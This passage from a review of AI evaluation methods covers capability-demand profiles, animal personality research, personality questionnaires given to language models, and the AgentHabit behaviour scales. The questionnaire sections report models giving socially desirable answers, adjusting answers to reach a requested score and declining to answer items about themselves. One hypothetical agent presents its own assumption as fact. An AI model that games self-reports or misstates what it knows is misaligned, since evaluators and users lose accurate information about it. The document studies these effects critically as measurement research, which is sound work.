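Researchers can also use the ratings to check what a benchmark measures. One set of civil service exam questions, presented as a test of logical reasoning, also required nearly every other ability. Several benchmarks of reasoning about time covered such a narrow range of difficulty that they could hardly distinguish a good model from a slightly better one.

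### Predicting which questions a model will pass

Zhou and colleagues tested whether the ratings could predict 15 models' results on individual questions. For each model, they trained a simple statistical program that used a question's 18 demand ratings and its guessing rating to estimate the model's chance of passing. They measured accuracy by the area under the curve, which is the chance that the program ranks a random question the model passed above a random one it failed. Ranking questions at random would score .50.

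The average was .84 for questions from familiar tasks, .81 for new tasks and .75 for benchmarks left out of the program's training. A language model trained to make the same predictions from the text of the questions also scored .84 on familiar tasks, but .79 on new tasks and much lower on new benchmarks. The ratings therefore seem to capture something about difficulty that carries over to other tests.

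Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for a wider audience, reports that the method is about 88% accurate for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. That figure probably comes from the areas under the curve for those models on familiar tasks (.88 and .87), which are not percentages of correct predictions.

Good predictions are also weaker evidence than they appear that the 18 scales measure separate abilities. Zhou and colleagues found that six of the scales predicted results almost as well as the full set. The scale for forming new concepts correlated above .80 with two others. A few broad kinds of difficulty could explain most of the predictive success. If so, an employer could trust the forecasts without trusting every entry in a model's profile.

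### Adapting the scales to jobs

Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to jobs in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*. They argue that a system that fails predictably can be more useful than a more accurate one that fails unpredictably, because the employer knows which cases a person should check.

Prunty and colleagues needed scales that suit both AI systems and jobs. They argue that O\*NET's skills do not, because these emphasise differences between adults rather than the basic abilities all adults share. McBer's competency models have the same gap. Fleishman's ability scales come closer, in their view, but include many physical abilities that don't apply to AI. Their argument is a good one against borrowing O\*NET's skills unchanged, but it is a weaker objection to Fleishman's method of rating what the work demands,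 which they largely follow.

Their own list has 18 capabilities, including several kinds of memory, planning, language, causal reasoning and object permanence (understanding that people and objects still exist when out of sight). Each capability has six anchored levels, from 0 to 5. Theory of mind, for example, means reasoning about what others want and believe. Solving a Sudoku alone is at level 0 on its scale, and realising that a child who cries after dropping an ice cream wanted to eat it is at level 1.

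Prunty and colleagues gathered questions from 22 benchmarks and had two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash, rate each one on all 18 scales. After they removed a few questions with invalid ratings, 19,535 remained.

The two raters agreed well on theory of mind (their ratings correlated at .81) but only modestly on working memory (.39) and mental simulation (.38). They hardly agreed on attention and inhibitory control (.09) or prospective memory (−.03), so Prunty and colleagues dropped these two. That was the right decision, but the remaining scales don't cover prospective memory, which means remembering to do what one had planned. An airline agent needs this ability if it promises to email a receipt after changing a ticket.

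When most questions are at level 1 or 2, raters can easily be within one level of each other without agreeing on which questions are harder. Prunty and colleagues are reassured that, for every capability they kept, the raters were within one level of each other on at least 74% of questions. But the two capabilities they dropped also exceeded that minimum, at 79% and 82%.

Gemini 3 Flash was also one of the six systems tested. Prunty and colleagues answer the worry about circularity by noting that a rater only applies a rubric that people wrote. That helps, but two language models could misread the same rubric in the same way. Asking people to rate a sample, as Zhou and colleagues did, would be a better check than adding another language model.

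### Merging sixteen capabilities into eight

Hard questions tended to demand many capabilities at once. If every question that requires a lot of planning also requires a lot of spatial reasoning, you can't tell from a system's passes and failures which of the two it lacks. Prunty and colleagues therefore merged capabilities whose ratings tended to rise and fall together. The table lists the eight remaining capabilities, with the average estimate for the six systems on the study's scale.

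| Merged capability | What it combines | Questions requiring it | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic memory | Remembering facts | 99% | 5.6 |
| Social cognition | Theory of mind, empathy | 42% | 4.1 |
| Language | Communicating in words | 100% | 4.0 |
| Information integration and control | Working memory, flexibility, metacognition, pattern recognition | 100% | 3.7 |
| Episodic memory | Remembering events | 50% | 3.2 |
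| Action planning and simulation | Planning, procedural memory, mental simulation, spatial reasoning | 94% | 2.0 |
| Instrumental reasoning | Causal reasoning, seeing what things can be used for | 92% | 1.2 |
| Object permanence | Knowing that unseen things still exist | 36% | 0.3 |

The merging made the estimates more stable but erased distinctions that matter to employers. Planning a complicated itinerary and following directions through a building now count as the same capability, though an airline would care much more about the itinerary. Nearly 3,000 of the questions come from two benchmarks about spatial relations and navigation in text, so a low score for "action planning" may partly reflect trouble with directions.

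Prunty and colleagues acknowledge that the merged capabilities may be conceptually distinct. Evaluators could measure them separately by finding or writing questions that demand a lot of one and little of the other.

### Averages and weakest links

The statistical model starts by calculating a margin for each capability that a question requires:

margin = capability − demand

A margin is the agent's capability minus the level the question requires. The same gap determines the chance of passing in the Rasch model, except that one question can now have several margins. Suppose a rebooking request requires planning at level 2 and language at level 3, and the agent's capabilities are 3 for planning and 1.5 for language. Its margins are +1 for planning and −1.5 for language.

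The chance of success depends on how these combine. Under a compensatory rule, strength in one capability can make up for weakness in another, so the model averages the margins. Under a weakest-link rule, only the lowest margin counts. Prunty and colleagues use a rule between the two:

combined margin = −(1/τ) × log(average of exp(−τ × margin))

The setting τ controls how much the weakest capability matters. As τ approaches zero, the combined margin approaches the ordinary average, and as τ grows, it approaches the lowest margin. The study uses τ = 1. In the example, exp(−1) is 0.37 and exp(1.5) is 4.48, so their average is about 2.42 and the combined margin is −log(2.42), or −0.89.

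The model then adds an intercept, a constant that raises or lowers the chance of success on every question:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(intercept + combined margin)))

With an intercept of 0, the three rules give different predictions for the same agent:

| Rule | Combined margin | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Average | −0.25 | 44% |
| The study's rule | −0.89 | 29% |
| Weakest link | −1.50 | 18% |

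The choice of rule matters even more for deciding how to improve the agent. If the developer raises its planning from 3 to 5 without changing its language, the chance of success rises to 68% under averaging but only to 31% under the study's rule, and it stays at 18% under the weakest-link rule.

Either extreme may be right for some tasks. Someone with a poor memory for plans can compensate by writing them down, but good spatial reasoning doesn't help a driver who has never learned to work the controls. The study, however, applies one rule to all 19,535 questions.

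### Tests on synthetic agents

Nobody knows a real system's true capabilities, so Prunty and colleagues tested the method on 20 synthetic agents. They gave each agent invented capabilities, used the model to simulate its answers, and then tried to recover the capabilities from those answers.

With averaging, the estimates for information integration and control correlated at only .61 with the true values. Nearly every question requires this capability, so its contribution is hard to separate from those of the other capabilities. With τ = 1, the correlation rose to .83. For language it rose from .67 to .90, while for instrumental reasoning it fell from .89 to .76. Prunty and colleagues chose τ = 1 because it gave the highest minimum correlation across capabilities.

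The overall level of an agent's capabilities was harder to recover. Suppose an agent has a capability of 3 in planning and 1.5 in language, and an intercept of 0. If both capabilities were 2 points higher and the intercept were −2, the model would predict the same chance of success on any question that requires either or both. The agent's answers can therefore show that it is 1.5 points better at planning than at language, but not how good it is at either.

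When each agent had its own intercept, the estimated overall levels correlated at only .12 with the true ones. Prunty and colleagues then made all the agents share an intercept, so that a difference in overall success had to come from a difference in capabilities, and the correlation rose to .98. But the levels are now relative to the group, so adding or removing a system may shift them. Zhou and colleagues designed ADeLe partly to avoid that dependence.

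These results show that the method can recover AI systems' capabilities well if the systems work as the model assumes. They provide no evidence for that assumption, because Prunty and colleagues used the same model to create the answers and to analyse them. Synthetic capabilities were easier to recover with τ = 1, but real abilities may not combine that way. One could test this by fitting each version of the rule to part of a real system's answers and comparing how well each predicts the rest. Prunty and colleagues leave the question of how abilities combine on real tasks to future work.

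### Strengths and weaknesses of six systems

Prunty and colleagues tested three Google Gemini models and three OpenAI models (GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 nano and o4-mini). On average, the systems were strongest in semantic memory, social cognition and language, and weakest in planning, instrumental reasoning and object permanence. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash had the highest overall levels. The largest gap was in planning, where Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.25 and the next-best system scored 2.37.

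The scores of 5.6 for semantic memory and 0.3 for object permanence suggest that a high demand for factual knowledge caused the systems little extra trouble, whereas even a low demand for object permanence made failure more likely. Prunty and colleagues define each scale's levels separately and don't assume that level 4 on one is equivalent to level 4 on another. Comparing scores across scales is therefore not enough to conclude that chatbots know a lot but plan badly.

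Raw pass rates differed much less than the estimates. The systems passed 59.0% of questions that required semantic memory and 56.8% of those that required instrumental reasoning, and most questions required both. The large difference in the estimates comes from the demand ratings and the rule for combining margins, so mistakes in either could change it a lot.

The three weakest capabilities were also the hardest to separate from the others. Some individual results are also odd. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest pass rate of the six systems (44.8%) but by far the highest score for object permanence. GPT-4o mini had the second-lowest pass rate but scored highest for instrumental reasoning. These may be genuine strengths, or the model may have attributed some failures to the wrong capability. Comparing systems on new questions that mainly test object permanence would help settle this.

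Most of the questions are short text problems, and no merged capability reaches level 5 on any of them. The results describe language models without the tools and memory that a harness provides. Prunty and colleagues note that software that keeps track of things in the background can in effect supply object permanence. An airline agent with a low object permanence score may therefore do well if its harness lists every open booking. An agent with a good score may still lose track of a booking during a long conversation.

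### What employees said their work requires

To describe jobs on the same scales, Prunty and colleagues surveyed employees in six broad areas of work, from warehouses to programming, and kept 410 responses after quality checks. Each person chose the five most important activities in their job from a list of 18, such as checking, researching and building rapport. For each activity, they imagined equipping a robot helper, picked the five capabilities it would need most, and divided 100 points among those five.

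Respondents gave high weights to planning, language, and semantic, working and procedural memory for nearly every activity. They gave social abilities more weight for work with clients, and pattern recognition more weight for analysis. Respondents from partner companies and those recruited online gave similar weights for most activities, so the main pattern probably doesn't depend on how the researchers recruited them.

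But the survey partly brings back the problem with O\*NET's skills. Respondents asked to name five important capabilities seldom chose object permanence, spatial reasoning or metacognition. Prunty and colleagues suspect this is because people are less aware of using them. As a result, the capability on which the AI systems scored lowest has little effect on their suitability for most jobs.

### A suitability score is not a chance of success

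The study combines the two sets of results by averaging a system's capabilities according to the employees' weights:

suitability = sum of (weight × capability)

Here, capability and suitability are both on the study's logarithmic scale. Suppose rebooking depends 60% on planning and 40% on language. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.25 and 5.03 on these, so its suitability is 0.6 × 4.25 + 0.4 × 5.03, or about 4.56. With the same weights, it would get the same score for moving one passenger to a later flight as for rebooking 300 passengers during a strike, because the formula includes how much each capability matters but not how much of it the task demands.

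Prunty and colleagues say that the score is not a probability of success, and recommend using it to choose which applications to try first. Even for that purpose, some results are hard to believe. Averaged over the six systems, suitability was 2.76 for writing code and 2.43 for using physical tools, with overlapping 95% intervals. The scales omit physical abilities, so the second score doesn't account for the main obstacle to using physical tools, which is that these language models have no hands.

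The score for writing code may be too low for a different reason. Only about 20 people supplied the weights, and they described what a person needs for the job. Prunty and colleagues suggest that human programmers rely heavily on planning and procedural memory, while AI systems often succeed through statistical pattern matching. If so, a system could write code well while scoring badly on the abilities that people say the job requires.

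The profiles were also of little use for matching different systems to different jobs. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first for all 18 activities and had the highest overall pass rate, so an employer choosing among the six would have picked it from the pass rates alone. The order below first place changed slightly between activities. For instance, GPT-4o mini rose to third for building rapport.

Rating the demands of real work would be better than asking which capabilities matter. Prunty and colleagues agree, but say most roles lack a suitable collection of tasks to rate. An airline with a few hundred representative requests has such a collection. It could rate each request on the same scales, predict which ones an agent would pass, and compare the predictions with the agent's actual results. If the agent's pass rate on similar requests predicted those results just as well, the airline wouldn't need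 the profiles.

### Putting people on the same scales

Prunty and colleagues plan to give each person a small selection of the same questions, since no one could answer all 19,535. The results would place workers and AI systems on common scales, and an employer could use them to decide which tasks to give to a person, an AI system or both together. Prunty and colleagues also propose analysing many people or systems in a single statistical model, which could estimate whether a one-level increase in demand matters more for some capabilities than for others.

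Human results would also test the scales. Prunty and colleagues designed the levels so that, roughly, most adults could meet level 1 and only a small minority level 5, but they don't claim the levels match those proportions. If most adults failed the level 1 questions for working memory, the rubric would need changing.

Before comparing profiles, researchers would also have to test for measurement invariance, that is, whether the questions measure the same abilities in models and people. Models may have seen some of the questions in training, and other questions may be unfair to people. For example, a person may take for granted that a ball behind a screen still exists, but fail a text problem about it because the wording is confusing.

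## Personality traits in animals and language models

The profiles in the previous section describe what an AI system can do, whereas personality traits describe what someone tends to do. Psychologists usually describe human personality with five broad traits, the Big Five: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and other negative emotions). They mostly measure these with questionnaires, on which people rate how well statements such as "I am the life of the party" describe them.

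Many researchers have had language models answer personality questionnaires. Animals can't answer them, so people who study animal personality have had to find other evidence.

### What a trait claim requires

Gosling and Vazire (2002), in *Are we barking up the right tree*, judged animal traits by criteria from the person–situation debate, a long argument among psychologists about whether people are consistent enough to have traits. By these criteria, a friendly dog should be friendlier than most dogs next month as well as today, and with joggers as well as with its owner's guests. People who know the dog should agree that it is friendly, and their ratings should predict behavior they haven't seen, such as how it will treat a new vet.

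Walter Mischel started that debate with his book *Personality and Assessment* (1968). He found that scores on trait questionnaires seldom correlated above about .30 with what people did, and that behaviour in one situation predicted behaviour in a different one no better. A correlation of .30 leaves 91% of the variance unexplained. Some of his evidence came from Hartshorne and May, who in the 1920s gave thousands of schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal. Their tests correlated with one another at only about .23 on average, so a child who copied answers in class wasn't much more likely than others to cheat at a party game.

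Seymour Epstein replied in 1979 that psychologists were expecting too much of single acts. One act is like one exam question, which is a poor measure of how much a student knows. He showed that people's behaviour and feelings on one day did not predict those on another day well, but averages over many days were far more consistent. The formula for averaging judges' ratings, given in the section on anchored scales, shows why. If single tests of honesty correlate at .23, the average of ten has a reliability of 10 × .23 / (1 + 9 × .23), or about .75.

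This reply defends traits as descriptions of average behavior. Mischel's point about single situations still holds, because an average doesn't help predict whether a child will cheat tomorrow. He later argued that people are consistent in a more specific way, through stable "if–then" patterns. For example, one child is regularly aggressive when other children tease him but not when an adult tells him off, and another child is the reverse. Averaging over both situations would make the two children look the same.

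### An inner cause or a summary of acts

Even a perfectly consistent average doesn't settle what a trait is. Many psychologists treat a trait as something inside the person that causes the behaviour, as Borsboom and colleagues' definition of validity also requires. Buss and Craik (1983), in *The Act Frequency Approach to Personality*, proposed a more modest interpretation, in which calling Mary arrogant means that she has performed many arrogant acts over some period compared with other people. Judges decide which acts are good examples of arrogance, and an observer counts them.

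A trait that only summarizes past behavior can help predict future behavior, just as a driver's past accidents help an insurer set a premium, but it can't explain that behavior. If calling Mary arrogant only means that she often interrupts and boasts, her arrogance can't be the reason she interrupted someone this morning.

For an AI agent, the frequency claim is fairly easy to check. An airline could find that one agent skipped the fare rules in 12 of 200 trajectories and another in 60. The causal claim is stronger because it implies that the same thing in the first agent makes it careful with fare rules, refunds and passport details, and that changing that thing would change all three behaviors.

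### Animal personality without self-report

Gosling, Kwan and John (2003) compared how accurately people judge personality in dogs and in humans. Dog owners rated themselves and their dogs, and someone who knew both also rated them. The dog scales covered energy, affection, emotional reactivity and intelligence, which are roughly canine versions of extraversion, agreeableness, neuroticism and openness. Strangers then rated the dogs' behaviour in tests at a dog park. The researchers checked whether each rater's answers were consistent, whether raters agreed with each other, and whether the ratings matched the dogs' behaviour. By all three criteria, judgements of dogs were as accurate as judgements of humans.

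Owners might project their own personalities onto their pets, but Kwan, Gosling and John (2008), in *Anthropomorphism as a special case of social perception*, found that people did so no more with dogs than with other people. Raters might also agree because they share a stereotype about Labradors, so the match between ratings and behaviour is the most valuable of the three results.

Biologists often skip the ratings and record what animals do. They measure consistency as repeatability:

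repeatability = variance among individuals / (variance among individuals + variance within individuals)

Repeatability is .50 if crickets differ from one another as much as each cricket varies from day to day. *The repeatability of behaviour* (Bell, Hankison and Laskowski, 2009) combined 759 estimates from 114 studies of 98 species, ranging from fruit flies to elephant seals, and the average was .37. Mating, habitat choice and aggression were the most repeatable, and activity, mate preference and migration were the least. Behaviour was more repeatable in the wild than in the laboratory, although one might expect a changing environment to make animals less consistent. It was also more repeatable when researchers took the measurements within a year of each other, but this pattern appeared only after Bell and colleagues excluded two unusually large studies.

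Bell and colleagues consider a repeatability of .37 strong support for individual differences, yet it is hardly larger than the .30 that Mischel thought so damaging. They were asking whether animals are consistent at all, while Mischel was asking whether traits are consistent enough to predict what someone will do. Epstein's argument also applies, because .37 describes a single observation, and the average of seven would have a reliability of about .80. But repeatability is an easier test, because it usually compares the same behaviour on different occasions, whereas Mischel also wanted consistency across situations.

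When researchers have separated the effects of the individual animal and the situation on behaviour, the situation has often mattered more. In *Consistency and flexibility of character in free-ranging male African elephants*, individual differences accounted for 14% of the variance in aggression and the social setting for 27%. For retreating from other elephants, the figures were 1% and 50%. Consistent differences between individuals were statistically significant for only five of the ten behaviours. This resembles the assessment centre results, where the exercise explained far more than the competency did.

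Behaviour in a test may also not predict behaviour in ordinary life. *Behaviour in captivity predicts some aspects of natural behaviour, but not others* compares wild crickets' behaviour in a laboratory with their behaviour in the field. Shyness, activity and exploration were all similarly repeatable in the laboratory (.25, .32 and .29). Activity and exploration there predicted similar behaviour in the wild, but shyness did not, and researchers could not have known this from the laboratory data alone.

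Some differences in behavior between individual animals last a long time. In *Active crocodiles are less sociable*, which followed 118 crocodiles over ten years, daily activity had a repeatability of .37 and sociability .13. *Personality Consistency in Dogs* combined 31 studies and found an average correlation of .43 between assessments of the same dogs at different times. Older dogs were more consistent, which gives some support to dog experts who distrust "puppy tests".

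Repeatability, like McBer's competency models, does not detect qualities that all the individuals share. If all developers trained their models to be equally polite, a study of differences between models would not identify politeness as a trait.

### Which human traits animals have

Gosling and John (1999) reviewed 19 studies of personality in 12 non-human species, using the Big Five plus dominance and activity as a provisional framework. Extraversion, neuroticism and agreeableness appeared in the most species, followed by openness. Only chimpanzees had a separate dimension of conscientiousness. They found modest evidence for a separate dominance dimension and very little for a separate activity dimension.

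Animal studies seldom find conscientiousness, perhaps because it requires planning or a grasp of rules that most animals lack, or because researchers seldom recorded behaviour that would reveal it. Factor analysis can only find dimensions that are present in the data. Either way, researchers kept the idea of a trait and let the list of traits vary between species, so an octopus can have a personality without having every human trait. Much of the work on language models has instead started with the human list and questionnaire.

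### Giving questionnaires to language models

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, gave 18 models two Big Five questionnaires, with 300 and 44 items, and 11 tests of related attributes, such as aggression and creativity. A single set of answers from one model can't show whether two scores correlate, so they created 1,250 simulated respondents for each model. Each respondent was a combination of one of 50 short self-descriptions (one includes "My favorite food is mushroom ravioli"), one of five wordings of the instructions and one of five versions of the answer scale. The model answered each item without seeing its earlier answers.

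The results depended mainly on instruction tuning, further training that teaches a model to follow instructions. Without it, Google's PaLM 62B gave inconsistent answers to questions on the same scale, with internal consistency between −.55 and .67. The tuned versions averaged in the mid to high .90s. Scores for the same trait on the two questionnaires correlated at .90 on average for both Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o, and at zero for the untuned Llama 2 70B. Serapio-García and colleagues also required same-trait correlations to exceed correlations between different traits by at least .40 on average. Flan-PaLM 540B (.51) and GPT-4o (.48) met this requirement, but GPT-3.5 Turbo (.28) did not.

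The researchers could steer the scores with prompts, though much more in some models than in others. Each prompt set a trait at one of nine levels, using adjectives such as "silent" and "talkative" with qualifiers such as "extremely". Moving from the lowest level to the highest changed Flan-PaLM 540B's typical score by 3.67 of a possible 4 points, and Mistral 7B Instruct's by only 0.78.

Two questionnaires might agree simply because both are questionnaires. To check for this, Serapio-García and colleagues had four models write social media posts under the same prompts and used text-analysis software to rate the personality in the posts. Questionnaire scores correlated with these ratings at .67 on average, compared with .38 in earlier research on people.

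That comparison makes the models look better than it should, because a prompt such as "you are extremely talkative" changes both the questionnaire answers and the posts, and the human participants had no such prompt. If the prompted level correlates at .90 with the questionnaire and .75 with the posts, the two will correlate at about .68 (.90 × .75) even if nothing else connects them. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a developer can set the tone of a model's writing and that a questionnaire can detect the change, but it is much weaker evidence of how the model behaves without an assigned personality.

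The "individuals" here are prompts. A reliability in the .90s means that GPT-4o's or Flan-PaLM's scores consistently distinguish between 1,250 prompts, some of which differ only in the wording of the answer scale. It doesn't mean that GPT-4o reliably differs from Flan-PaLM.

*Limited ability of LLMs to simulate human psychological behaviours* (Petrov, Serapio-García and Rentfrow, 2024) found that GPT-4's answers had promising statistical properties when it played people with generic descriptions. The results were poor when GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 played characters based on the demographic details of real people.

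Serapio-García and colleagues' work later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. In *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits*, an announcement from St John's College, Cambridge, Serapio-García presents the method as a way to test how well an AI evaluation predicts real-world behaviour. That is the right test, and the next study found a case where questionnaires fail it.

### Do the answers match what models write?

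Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, compared how eight open models answered questionnaires with how the models were likely to respond to users. Both measures covered the Big Five traits and ten values, such as benevolence, power and hedonism. To measure likely responses to users, they took 104 real requests for advice, opinions and ideas, each with five possible responses, and calculated the probability each model assigned to each response. Earlier research had linked many of these responses to traits or values by finding which people thought a response resembled their own thinking. A model counts as agreeable on this measure if it assigns relatively high probabilities to responses that agreeable people identify with.

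They then ranked the traits within each model from strongest to weakest. The rankings from a long and a short Big Five questionnaire correlated at .77 on average, but the rankings from responses to users correlated with those from the two questionnaires at only .26 and .11. For values, the questionnaires correlated with each other at .74 and with the responses to users at about .30.

With only five traits to rank, the correlations for single models are very noisy. For Qwen 3 235B, the response measure correlated at .90 with the long questionnaire and .05 with the short one. The average gap between the two kinds of comparison is more trustworthy, and it was statistically significant for both traits and values. Song and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the response measure, which is that it scores responses someone else wrote, and a model might express agreeableness differently when it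 writes freely.

Song and colleagues used the human data to check whether the two measures were just about different things. People's questionnaire scores predicted which responses they identified with, so some connection was to be expected in models too. But the people were rating how similar the responses were to their own thoughts, which is still a form of self-report, and nobody observed what they did.

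### Recognising the question

Song and colleagues suggest that models answer questionnaires so consistently because they can recognise what each item measures. "I see myself as someone who has a forgiving nature", for example, obviously concerns agreeableness. Asked which trait or value an item measures, the models scored about .83 for the long Big Five questionnaire, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both wrong answers and missed ones. They scored .09 for the responses to users. A model that recognises the trait can give matching answers to every item about it, and can choose the answers that sound best. The models' questionnaire profiles did favour benevolence and agreeableness over power and neuroticism.

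The researchers tested this explanation by rewriting the items to make the trait less obvious. "Is talkative" became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". The intended trait had explained 49% of the variance in the Big Five answers, but explained 24% after the rewrite. This share fell in all eight models. For values, the share fell from 53% to 43%, which might have been due to chance.

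The same idea could explain why Serapio-García and colleagues obtained good scores only from tuned models. Tuning may raise scores partly by making models better at identifying what a question is about. In four pairs of models, Song and colleagues found that instruction tuning raised the share of variance explained by the intended value from 42% to 61% with the original items, but the share stayed at about 45% with the rewritten items. Four pairs are too few to be conclusive, and the Big Five items showed no consistent pattern of this kind.

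The models may also have seen the questionnaires during training. Song and colleagues cite evidence from Han and others that models can reproduce items from well-known questionnaires and adjust their answers to reach a requested score. Memorisation is a problem even if a model's answers aren't skewed towards looking good, because the model may have learned from articles about the test which items go together. Rewriting an item removes both the obvious word and the familiar sentence, so the rewriting experiment can't show whether a model recognises what the item measures or remembers its wording. An evaluator could separate the two by writing new items that are just as obvious as the old ones. If the answers were still as consistent, memory of the exact wording would not explain the consistency.

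Asking models to play demographic groups also affected the two measures differently. When told to be young, old, left-wing or right-wing, the models changed their answers to the longer values questionnaire much as those groups differ in a European survey. The similarity to the survey differences averaged .60 for the questionnaire and −.03 for responses to users, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The prompts in the social media experiment named the trait itself, which may explain why its results seem to contradict these. A prompt such as "extremely talkative" describes how to write more directly than "aged over 80" does.

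### Factor structure and measurement invariance

A questionnaire can be used to compare models with people only if it measures the same thing in both (measurement invariance), and human questionnaires often don't. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) summarises much of the evidence. Dorner and others found that three models tended to agree with statements regardless of content, even contradictory ones, by up to 1.5 points on the answer scale. The items also didn't group into five factors as they do for people, even when the usual measure of internal consistency was acceptable. Salecha and others found that models' answers moved towards the socially desirable end by up to 1.2 standard deviations as the models saw more items in one session.

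A tendency to agree with any statement can look like a personality trait. Suppose an extraversion scale has six items like "I am talkative" and two like "I am quiet", which the researcher scores in reverse. A model that adds one point to every answer gains a point on each of the first six items and loses a point on each of the other two, so its average extraversion score rises by half a point ((6 − 2)/8). With four items of each kind, the bias would cancel out.

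*AIPsychoBench* (2025) found that models often decline to answer questionnaire items about themselves, and that their scores change with the language of the questionnaire. Bilingual people, by contrast, generally get similar results in either language. A role-playing prompt reduced the refusals, but the scores may then describe the role rather than the model.

*The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) treats each of 50 models as an individual and compares their responses to 45 questionnaires. A single component accounted for 47.1% of the variance between models. Describing human personality typically takes several dimensions, so this suggests that models differ in a simpler way. They might differ mainly in how strongly their training favours desirable answers, but the size of the component doesn't show what causes it, as is also true of the general factor in ability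 scores.

*Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) reports on 56 models that took both questionnaires and behavioural tasks on personality and attitudes to risk. It concludes that the traits the tests target do not drive the differences between models. If so, a ranking of models by "conscientiousness" score would mostly reflect something other than conscientiousness.

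Results are better when models imitate particular people. A "digital twin" is a model that receives information about a real person and answers as that person. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) tests whether the twins' answers to Big Five items group together as people's do. For Gemma-4-31B-it, they generally did. For Qwen 3.5 Plus, items had to be removed under most conditions, and with one kind of input the grouping failed altogether. For DeepSeek V4-Flash, the item most often removed was about preferring routine work, which is meant to indicate low openness.

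These results are consistent with the failures above. A twin's answers can have the human structure because the model has learned how human traits go together, and a novelist's characters might pass the same test. The structure would then describe the simulated people, and the model's own tendencies could be quite different.

### What has the trait?

A dog's personality traits clearly belong to the dog, but a language model's could belong to the weights (the numbers that training fixes), the model together with a prompt, or a single conversation. Researchers who disagree about whether models have traits often mean different things by "model".

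One position is that traits are real dispositions of the model itself, so the individual that has them is the set of weights. If that is right, differences between models should persist when the prompt, language and task change, and should predict behaviour as well as answers. It would be evidence against this position if one model were more careful than another under one ordinary prompt and less careful under the next. The questionnaire evidence for it is weak, because a habit of agreeing can produce lasting differences in scores. Song and colleagues found some support in models' likely responses, where instruction tuning changed the values expressed in broadly similar ways across models, with an average similarity of .78. Training evidently shifts what models tend to write, though these shifts didn't match the ones on the questionnaire.

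Aggregation matters here too. Suppose researchers run agents based on many models under many system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) and find that the choice of model accounts for 15% of the variance in how often an agent checks the fare rules. If they averaged each model's results over ten prompts, the differences between models would have a reliability of about .64. They could then fairly call one model more careful than another, but an airline that uses a single prompt would learn little from that comparison.

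Others hold that the trait belongs to a character. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role play with large language models*, suggest thinking of a chatbot as playing a part, which allows people to describe its behaviour in psychological terms without attributing human qualities to the underlying model. The individual that has the trait is then the model together with its prompt. The steering experiments fit this view well, but it would be wrong if behaviour barely changed between very different characters, or if a character's traits appeared only in questionnaires, as happened with the demographic prompts. If the same prompt produced a cautious agent with one model and a reckless one with another, the prompt alone couldn't define the character.

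For an employer, the sensible unit is usually the model with its prompt, because that is what the employer deploys. However, the drift that Salecha and others found suggests that even this unit may not be stable. If an agent's behaviour depends heavily on the conversation so far, the individual is closer to the conversation than to the model with its prompt. Traits would then be of little use for prediction, because each conversation happens only once.

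The third position, that personality is a human concept misapplied to software, has a narrow version and a broad one. The narrow version is that the Big Five and their questionnaires don't suit language models, and most of the evidence so far favours it. Refuting it would require showing that the questionnaire items group as they do in people, after correcting for the tendency to agree and to give socially desirable answers, and that the scores predict what models do when the prompt doesn't name the trait.

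The failure of personality questionnaires on models doesn't show that they have no traits of any kind, just as the lack of a conscientiousness factor in most species didn't show that animals have no personality. On Buss and Craik's account, a trait requires only a stable difference in how often someone performs certain acts, so a model could have one without feelings or a self-image. Differences between agents that recur across tasks and that independent observers can recognise would be evidence that models have traits. Researchers can look for these differences as Bell and colleagues did with animals, by recording what each agent does on many occasions without asking it to describe itself.

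## Rating how agents work: the AgentHabit behaviour scales

*AGENTHABIT* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach. It describes the working habits of 18 language models on 23 scales, based on how they carried out everyday tasks such as planning, shopping and giving financial advice. Song also led the study in the previous section that compared models' questionnaire answers with their likely responses to users.

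### How 716 proposals became 23 scales

The researchers started from published statistics on what people ask Anthropic's Claude to do. They left out requests that were mainly about software engineering, sorted the rest into 17 areas and wrote one task for each area. In one task, a homeowner in New Jersey who spends about $2,400 a year on electricity asks whether to buy solar panels. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol plays the user and reveals some facts only if the agent asks for them. The agent can search the web, run Python code and ask the user questions. Eight models each did every task three times, which produced 408 trajectories.

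Three of the researchers each spent more than 20 hours reading all 408 and noting how the agents differed. Three language models did the same task. The researchers proposed 133 scales and the language models 583, with a lot of overlap. A language model merged the 716 proposals into 29, and the researchers cut these to 23 by combining duplicates and removing scales on which the differences didn't recur across tasks.

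Each scale has a definition, a few labels and a rule for choosing among them. One scale covers how an agent handles missing information. Suppose a customer asks an airline's agent for "a later flight" without saying how much later. The agent could ask and wait, suggest a flight while asking, suggest one and state its assumption, treat its assumption as a fact, or leave the flight out of its reply without explanation. Under this scale's rule, the rater finds the first missing fact that could change the result and judges the agent's first response to it, so two raters should be judging the same response.

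The procedure resembles the one for building a behaviourally anchored scale, with some important differences:

| | Behaviourally anchored scale | AgentHabit |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Incidents that people who know the job recall | Complete records of 408 attempts |
| Dimensions | People who know the job name them at the start | Readers propose them after comparing the records |
| Check on clarity | A second group sorts the incidents (retranslation) | Raters apply the finished scales to new attempts |
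| Ambiguous behaviour | Researchers drop it from the form | Raters still have to label it |
| Points on the scale | How effective the behaviour is | What kind of behaviour it is |

The last row is the main difference. A nurse rated 6 on an anchored scale is better than a nurse rated 3, but an agent that asks questions before answering isn't necessarily better than one that asks afterwards. Song and colleagues give the example of parents who want to limit a child's tablet use. One parent would welcome a question about the device, while another would find it an unnecessary delay.

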